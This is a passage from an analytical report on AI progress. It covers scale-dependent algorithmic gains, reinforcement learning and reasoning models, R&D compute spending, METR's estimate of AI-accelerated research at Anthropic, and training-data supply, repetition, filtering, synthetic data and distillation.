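The first two changes depend on scale and together account for 88% of the logarithmic gain, or (2.55 + 0.57) / 3.53. This share does not depend on the exact value of the second factor, 3.7. The researchers measured a Transformer with balanced data and then used the 3.7 to calculate how a Kaplan-style one would have performed, so a smaller second factor would make the first one larger.

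The reconstruction falls short of the estimated 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but covers 81% of it on a logarithmic scale. Much commentary uses different numbers, from an earlier version of the paper. Epoch AI, for example, cites that version's Transformer gains of 6.3 and 26 and its total of more than 20,000 at about 10^23 FLOP.

If most gains depend on scale, the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on the model used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year without changing the design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of 2, if the mixture-of-experts gain is constant. A study that used the LSTM as its baseline would therefore record rapid algorithmic progress, even though the algorithms had not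 changed.

The benefits also vary with scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions may have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only about 20 in a decade, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give for hardware. A developer with a small budget therefore gained much less from the Transformer than one at the frontier did.

### How well the reconstruction holds up

The experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and a small error in a slope becomes a large error when extrapolated that far. Gundlach and colleagues held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it in every case, so their dominance is better supported than the figure of 3,360. Epoch AI also cautions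 that the effect of scale may itself change at larger scales, which varying the slope of a straight line cannot test.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and have published little similar work on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the step size for both designs and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their single-layer one, but they accept that better settings could narrow the gap.

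The reconstruction may instead underestimate the gain from mixture-of-experts. It uses a constant gain of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimated a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimated 20 at 10^20 FLOP. Using 7 rather than 2 would raise the total to about 11,800 and the scale-dependent share to 97%.

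All the models learned from the same web text, so the experiments provide no evidence about data quality. Published estimates for data and tokenisers would multiply the total by about 5, to roughly 17,000, but the researchers left them out as too uncertain. The target of 22,000 is also uncertain, and the researchers cite an argument that it may be about ten times too high. In that case, their total would exceed the actual progress even without data and tokenisers.

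### Evidence from other experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had earlier divided improvements into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They estimated most gains from published results. In English-to-French translation, for example, the best earlier model had used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and a basic Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of about 23 times. A comparison of larger systems gave about 50 times. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain at between 3 and 46 times. Gundlach and colleagues' lines give 77 times at 2017 compute levels, somewhat higher than both sets of estimates.

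Sanderson and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2 in two sizes. Two of the techniques they tested make attention more efficient. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares stored information between parts of the attention mechanism.

| Technique | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
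|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

A gain below 1 means that the technique wasted compute. Both attention techniques had gains below 1 in the smaller model and only slightly below 1 in the larger one, which fits the idea that some improvements depend on compute. The supposedly compute-independent techniques helped less in the larger model, and their combined gain fell by almost half. Tests at two model sizes, with a fixed 50,000 training steps, are too little evidence to sort techniques into two classes, but they show that testing at only one size can mislead.

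FlashAttention, the third technique in the combination, rearranges the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data to and from memory. It shortened training of the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes, but its compute-equivalent gain was 1.00 because the arithmetic stayed the same. Multi-query attention does little for training, but it made one part of a translation model about 12 times as fast when producing text. A measure based on training FLOP does not count either saving, though developers value both.

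Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, offers a rough judgement in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says frontier companies find many gains of about 1.2 times in their own research, some of about 2 times and occasionally one of about 10 times. Both accounts match the uneven pattern in the ablations, where a few changes contributed most of the benefit.

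### Reasoning models as an algorithmic gain

Post-training can raise a model's abilities by as much as a far larger pretraining run would. Reasoning models are the clearest example.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates this improvement by comparing OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The researchers fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much as it used. Across several models and three benchmarks, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

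Part of this gain requires extra computing power for every answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can respond with or without extended reasoning, so Epoch AI could separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. Each contributed roughly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 3. Extended reasoning made the model's output 10 to 20 times as long. The gain also varied by task: it was large in mathematics, where a program can check answers, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed none.

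### How reinforcement learning scales

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to compare two ways of improving a reasoning model. Raising reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold typically gave the same improvement as letting the model use 100 times as much compute per answer. These figures suggest that further progress through reinforcement learning would take a lot of compute. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the data are limited and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

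Larger experiments support the second point. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods. They described progress with an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R0 is the share it solves before this training. A is the ceiling R approaches as compute increases, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the run's results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

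Some algorithmic changes help a model approach its performance ceiling faster, and others raise the ceiling. In one test, using 32-bit numbers for the calculations in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. By that estimate, no amount of compute would get the older method to 55%, so the compute-equivalent gain for that target is undefined. When Khatri and colleagues removed the same change from their final combination of methods, it made little difference, which is another sign that improvements overlap.

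The pretrained model also affects how much reinforcement learning compute is needed. In the same study, a larger mixture-of-experts model used a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake an 8-billion-parameter model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, examined this relationship in chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained models on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more games improved faster.

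In Shen and colleagues' fitted model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning also rose with the compute budget, from about 20% to 28% as the best model size grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. The same link between pretraining and later improvement appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. These results suggest that reinforcement learning helps larger systems more, but Forethought notes that nobody has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with scale.

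Forecasts for reinforcement learning remain less dependable than for pretraining. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two video games and predicted performance at up to 100 times more compute. The predictions worked only after they replaced the average game score with a rating based on which agent did better on each level. In one game, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, and they doubt that every environment will have a scaling law.

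Results on one kind of task can also be a poor guide to results on others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse.

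## How algorithmic research gets done, and how much AI now speeds it up

Researchers think of many more possible improvements than a developer has the computing power to test in full training runs. They try the most promising ones in small models, retest the best of those in larger models, and put only a few into the final run. A good team picks ideas well and designs small tests that predict what will happen in a large model. Both skills save computing power, but teams still need it for experiments because they can rarely tell from theory whether a change will help.

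### From an idea to a final run

A developer with 200 ideas might test them in stages. Testing all 200 in runs a thousandth the size of the final run takes 20% as much compute as the final run. Testing the best 20 at a hundredth of the size takes another 20%, and testing the best four at a tenth takes 40%. The experiments therefore use 80% as much compute as the final run, even if none has to be repeated.

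The small-scale first round of tests can eliminate good ideas, because some improvements save more compute at larger scales. Suppose an improvement cuts the compute needed by a factor that doubles with every tenfold increase in scale and reaches 8 in the final run. In a run a thousandth of the size, the factor is 1, which means no saving, and a team that trusted the small test would drop the idea. The opposite mistake also happens, because some techniques help less in larger models, as Sanderson and colleagues found. Larger tests make both mistakes less likely, but a team can then test fewer ideas on the same budget.

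### What developers spend on experiments

OpenAI spent far more on development work in 2024 than on the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI started from press reports of figures OpenAI had shown investors: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI's accounts spread the cost of research compute over several years, which Epoch AI assumed meant two, so it put the actual 2024 cost at $2 billion. That brings training and research compute to about $5 billion in total.

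Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour, the run would have cost about $350 million. The final runs of all the released models cost roughly $500 million, or a tenth of the $5 billion.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the calculation for both companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

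| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Only part of the remaining spending went to compute for experiments, because it also covered synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These shares are of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, since chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix errors or wait to start the next run.

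A developer behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from published papers, rumours or the behaviour of its rivals' models. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea. Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to use in training. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu do not draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

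Spending on development has continued to rise. Epoch AI cites a projection of $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments. GPT-5's final training run was smaller, so a forecaster who looked only at final runs would have seen a decline.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI can speed up research by writing code, running experiments and analysing results. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure this speedup at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

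Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the work.

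The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

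A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

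Including Anthropic's newest unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the company's public models alone could fit a different pattern, with one sudden improvement from Mythos, a more capable line of models that appeared in April 2026, and no change in pace before or after. That pattern is harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

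METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and other factors would have raised it the rest of the way to 1.9. METR is substantially uncertain about this estimate and thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told METR of early signs that this might change.

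Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

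Anthropic's estimates are close to METR's. In a public document from August 2026, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and said it was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

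### Reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's progress sped up but doubts that AI assistance was the cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then continued at a steady pace. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models should now be improving at four times the original pace, but each company seems to have had only one doubling. A simpler explanation is that each company sped up when it scaled up reinforcement learning, which Anthropic did later. Few people credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents were too weak then.

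Public data give this argument some support. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. A second doubling is hard to see. The best score on the index rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 18 points a year, which is only 1.3 times the usual 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If the comparison starts with GPT-5 in August 2025, the rate is about 15 points a year. However, each score has an uncertainty of around three points, and the data leave out unreleased models and everything after June.

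The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation less well. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the company's progress sped up. The explanation works only if Anthropic waited that long to scale up reinforcement learning substantially, or if the benefits took that long to appear.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. If reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of Anthropic's training compute, the company could have scaled it up tenfold while its total stayed on trend. Figures for reinforcement learning compute alone would be a much better test. A sharp rise shortly before October 2025 would support the explanation, and steady growth would count against it. METR saw training compute broken down by type, so its 80% guess may already take this into account, but the public cannot see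 how.

Later data could also distinguish between the explanations. If a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning was the cause, Anthropic's pace should now level off or fall. If AI assistance is the cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if AI assistance is the cause, OpenAI should see a second acceleration, which nostalgebraist's account doesn't predict. Faster progress in pretraining would be especially informative, because more reinforcement learning can't lower the pretraining loss. OpenAI has reported that this loss has fallen faster since early 2026.

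Both causes may have contributed, along with others. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a jump when Mythos appeared, followed by a pace 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes, two named hiring as the largest or one of the two largest causes. Another preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. The evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

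### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If the growth of training compute stays the same, algorithms must make up the whole difference. When algorithms normally supply a share s of the growth in effective compute, doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

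R = 1 + 1/s

The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts this share at perhaps 60% to 80%, which makes R between 2.3 and 2.7.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

R = L^0.5 × X^0.5

L is research labour and X is experiment compute, each measured relative to its earlier trend. If X stays at 1, then L = R^2, so AI would have to make researchers 5 to 7 times as productive. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times. The requirement grows over time, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner and the remaining ones take more work. Cotra roughly estimates that a 10-fold speed-up is needed today.

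This result depends heavily on the exponents, which are guesses. For R = 2.5, the required speed-up is about 6 with a labour exponent of 0.5, 3.7 with 0.7 and 21 with 0.3. METR's public finding concerns training compute, so experiment compute may not have stayed on trend. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that faster growth in experiment compute or hiring could explain some of the acceleration. Davidson still considers the result evidence against the most extreme view of compute as a bottleneck, in which extra research labour barely helps.

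The same reasoning explains why a large speed-up in one kind of work may have a small overall effect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to algorithmic progress, and algorithms are only one source of AI progress.

Direct evidence of how much AI speeds up researchers is weak. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate. But METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of the company's staff and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

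Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Other METR staff disagree with the analysis. It assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, which may be too optimistic. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in a well-known programming benchmark.

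### AI agents in a research competition

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, allows a direct comparison between AI agents and human researchers. Contestants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, halving it every four to five months on average. Some of the winning methods have since been used in frontier-scale models.

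When METR published its analysis of contributions to the speedrun in April 2026, only four of the official records belonged to AI agents. That is few, given that compute hardly limits experiments in this competition. At $2 per chip per hour, one run at the record speed costs about 40 cents, so an agent could test hundreds of ideas for a few hundred dollars. But many of the records predate capable agents, and dozens of people had already found the easier improvements. METR (2026) recommends testing AI on such problems, because an improvement on work that people have already optimised heavily is more likely to be useful in practice.

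AI agents had set only four records by April, which gave no sign that they were making researchers ten times as productive, though METR assessed Anthropic six months later, when the company's models were stronger. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and left the other half unchanged, the researcher would be only twice as fast. To become ten times as fast, a researcher could do at most a tenth of the work at the old pace, so AI would have to speed up choosing ideas and interpreting results as well as coding. AI may do this when it works alongside people, even if agents alone set few records. If it doesn't, either labour matters more than Cotra's model assumes, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses.

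## Training data: quantity, quality and manufacture

Developers can improve a model's training data by collecting more of it, selecting it better or producing new data themselves. Large language models have learned mostly from public web text, which grows much more slowly than the compute available to process it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each year web text grows 3% while compute for pretraining quadruples. Developers have put more work into selecting and producing data, and researchers disagree about how much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from that work.

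### The stock of public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised) estimates how much text people have put on the public web. It starts from Google's index, estimated at about 250 billion pages. With an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token, that gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the paper arrives at 510 trillion for 2024.

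| Source | Estimated stock (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Much of this text is too low in quality to help a model. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. They also assumed that training on the good text several times would be equivalent to having 3 to 5 times as much of it. The two adjustments nearly cancel, which leaves an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

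The largest training datasets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 12 trillion tokens would grow to about 400 trillion in four years. The full forecast, which also allowed for limits on compute, gave 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Developers who train smaller models on extra text would do so about a year sooner.

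This forecast depends on past trends continuing, and its date has already changed. An earlier version predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that developers had since learned to make better use of their data, partly by training on the same sources more than once.

Published dataset sizes have not kept up with the trend of 2.4-fold growth a year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the trend would have taken the largest datasets to about 86 trillion by 2026. But *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion tokens for a model released that year, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for another, about 70% of them from Nvidia's public Nemotron datasets. Neither model comes from a frontier developer. Frontier developers rarely publish these figures, so their datasets may have kept growing.

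Other sources of human text would help less than their size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding both would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand is growing so fast. Using private messages would also violate privacy, and competing companies control the data. Paying people to write more would be impractical too, since ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

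### Legal access

Copyright limits how developers can use existing text. In the United States, those limits depend largely on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026), two California judges sided with AI companies on fair use in June 2025, though one said such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it remains unsettled whether training generative AI on copyrighted text is fair use.

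How a developer obtains its copies can matter as much as how it uses them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The sum is large for a single source of text, but a frontier developer, unlike a smaller one, could treat it as a cost of training.

### Training on the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works by training about 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on 44 billion unique tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

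They summarised the results in a formula:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, so four passes give R = 3. D' is the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and the experiments put it at about 15. The table applies the formula to 1 trillion unique tokens.

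| Passes | Tokens processed (trillion) | Equivalent fresh tokens (trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | No limit | 16.0 |

When a model trains on the same text more than once, the first three repetitions are almost as good as new text. For a dataset of 1 trillion tokens, going from 16 passes to 40 uses as much compute as processing 24 trillion tokens, but the benefit is equivalent to adding only 4.4 trillion new ones.

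Newer experiments suggest that the formula overstates the value of heavy repetition. In the formula, an extra pass over the data may not help, but it never makes the model worse. In practice, a model trained too many times on the same text overfits, meaning that it begins to memorise the text and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues observed overfitting but left it out of the formula because they expected developers to be able to prevent it.

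Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting to the standard scaling law. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to experiments. The penalty rises with each repetition, and it is larger for a big model with little unique text. The researchers then used a more detailed version of their formula, and two older ones, to choose the best model for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. They trained all three.

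| Formula used to choose the model | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scaling law, with repeated text counted as new | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

With the same data and compute, a larger model that read the text fewer times did best.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by comparing models of the same size trained on repeated and fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new data. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after 4 or 5 passes when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about 10 passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 formula, that point comes after about 25 passes. In about a quarter of the cases they could compare,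 nearly all with heavy repetition, a model did worse than if it had trained on the text only once.

The models in the main experiment had at most 361 million parameters, so the exact numbers may not hold for frontier models. Two to four passes over the data look safe in all three studies, but the formula's estimate of 15 trillion tokens for 40 passes is doubtful.

### Using extra compute to learn more from limited text

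A developer with plenty of compute and little text can also change how the model learns. Kim and colleagues trained on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute, and found that the usual training settings allowed far too much overfitting. The best setting for weight decay, which keeps parameters small and so discourages memorisation, was up to 30 times the usual value. Lovelace and colleagues found that increasing weight decay tenfold reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

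Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Three 300-million-parameter models together did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match all their methods combined. Running many models for every answer takes a lot of computation, but a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit.

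Changes to the model's design can also help when data is limited. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes a model that applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can use more compute without gaining parameters that would help it memorise. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) tested a different change that cut the unique data needed by 16% to 20% with one pass and by 41% with three. The "slowrun" benchmark, a counterpart to the NanoGPT speedrun, fixes the data at 100 million tokens and leaves compute almost unlimited, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026).

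All these methods use more compute to make up for limited data, so a text shortage need not stop progress, but it makes progress more expensive. The experiments used thousands of times less text than frontier models train on, and no one knows how much data the methods would save at frontier scale.

### Filtering and mixing

Raw web pages contain menus, spam and duplicated passages. Developers remove the worst pages with simple rules, delete duplicates and use a small model to score the remaining text for quality. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which ordinary filters reduced a sample of Common Crawl to 20% of its size. The best model was trained on only half of what was left. Adding back the other half was no better than repeating the best tenth.

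A tenth of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens is 13 trillion, close to the size of Motif 3's dataset. Quality standards may therefore partly explain why published datasets have stopped growing. Filtering also has diminishing returns. Muennighoff and colleagues found that it helped mainly with noisy datasets.

Developers also choose how much of each kind of text to include, often repeating scarce, valuable sources more than the rest. The mix can change during training. Motif 3 trained mostly on general text at first, then on gradually more mathematics, science, code and worked reasoning. Training on one kind of data can also improve performance on another. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English text was as useful as doubling the amount of text, even on tests that involved no code.

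### Removing a skill by removing data

Developers sometimes leave out data to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. The Chinese developer Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, because anyone can download the model and the copies cannot be recalled. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that skill. The company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

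*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's comparison between versions trained with and without this material. Moonshot used its own test, in which a model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the hacking material | 90.5% |
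| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Finding and exploiting a flaw requires much the same knowledge as writing and debugging software, which the model still learned from its coding data. Leaving out data probably works better for skills that depend on specific facts found in few other places.

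### Synthetic data

Synthetic data comes from a model or a program. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the usual process as a loop in which a model generates many examples from a small starting set, then the developer filters and scores them and keeps the best. The supply is potentially huge. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year.

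The quality of synthetic data is harder to secure than its quantity. When a model is trained repeatedly on its own output, its text can become less varied and less realistic. Mixing in human data reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games. Developers can automatically discard a wrong proof or a program that crashes, but they have no comparable way to check whether an essay is good.

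The way training examples are generated can matter more than their number. *Autodata* (2026) compared two methods of producing about 1,300 training tasks for a model with 4 billion parameters. In the newer method, an AI agent designed the tasks. On the harder of two tests, the model scored 0.37 before this training, 0.50 after training on tasks from the older method and 0.63 after training on the agent's tasks.

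Synthetic data now makes up a large part of the later stages of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model trained on 1.17 trillion tokens after the main pretraining stage. The developers' own systems produced 75% of the trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent at work. To keep the tasks realistic, the developers based them on real material, including 1.3 million office files. Many of their pipelines did not check the results, so checking may matter less when the source material is varied and the model generating the data is strong.

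### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

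By the usual accounting, that is a compute-equivalent gain of about 33. But the student could not have existed without the teacher. If training the teacher took 100 units of compute, training the student took 3, and the two together took 103. A developer that trained ten such students from the same teacher would use 130 units, or 13 per student, for a gain of less than 8. Analysts usually count only the student's 3 units, so they record the contribution of the teacher's compute as software progress.

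Generating the data also takes compute, about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training on it. A teacher model with 50 billion parameters uses 10^23 FLOP to generate 1 trillion tokens, while training a student model with 10 billion parameters on those tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Distillation can help a follower catch up cheaply without making it cheaper to advance the frontier. K2-Horizon's developers used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to create tasks and example solutions, which they found improved their model. The Decoder reports that US government science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, part of K3's apparent efficiency came from Anthropic's compute.

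### Expert examples and RL environments

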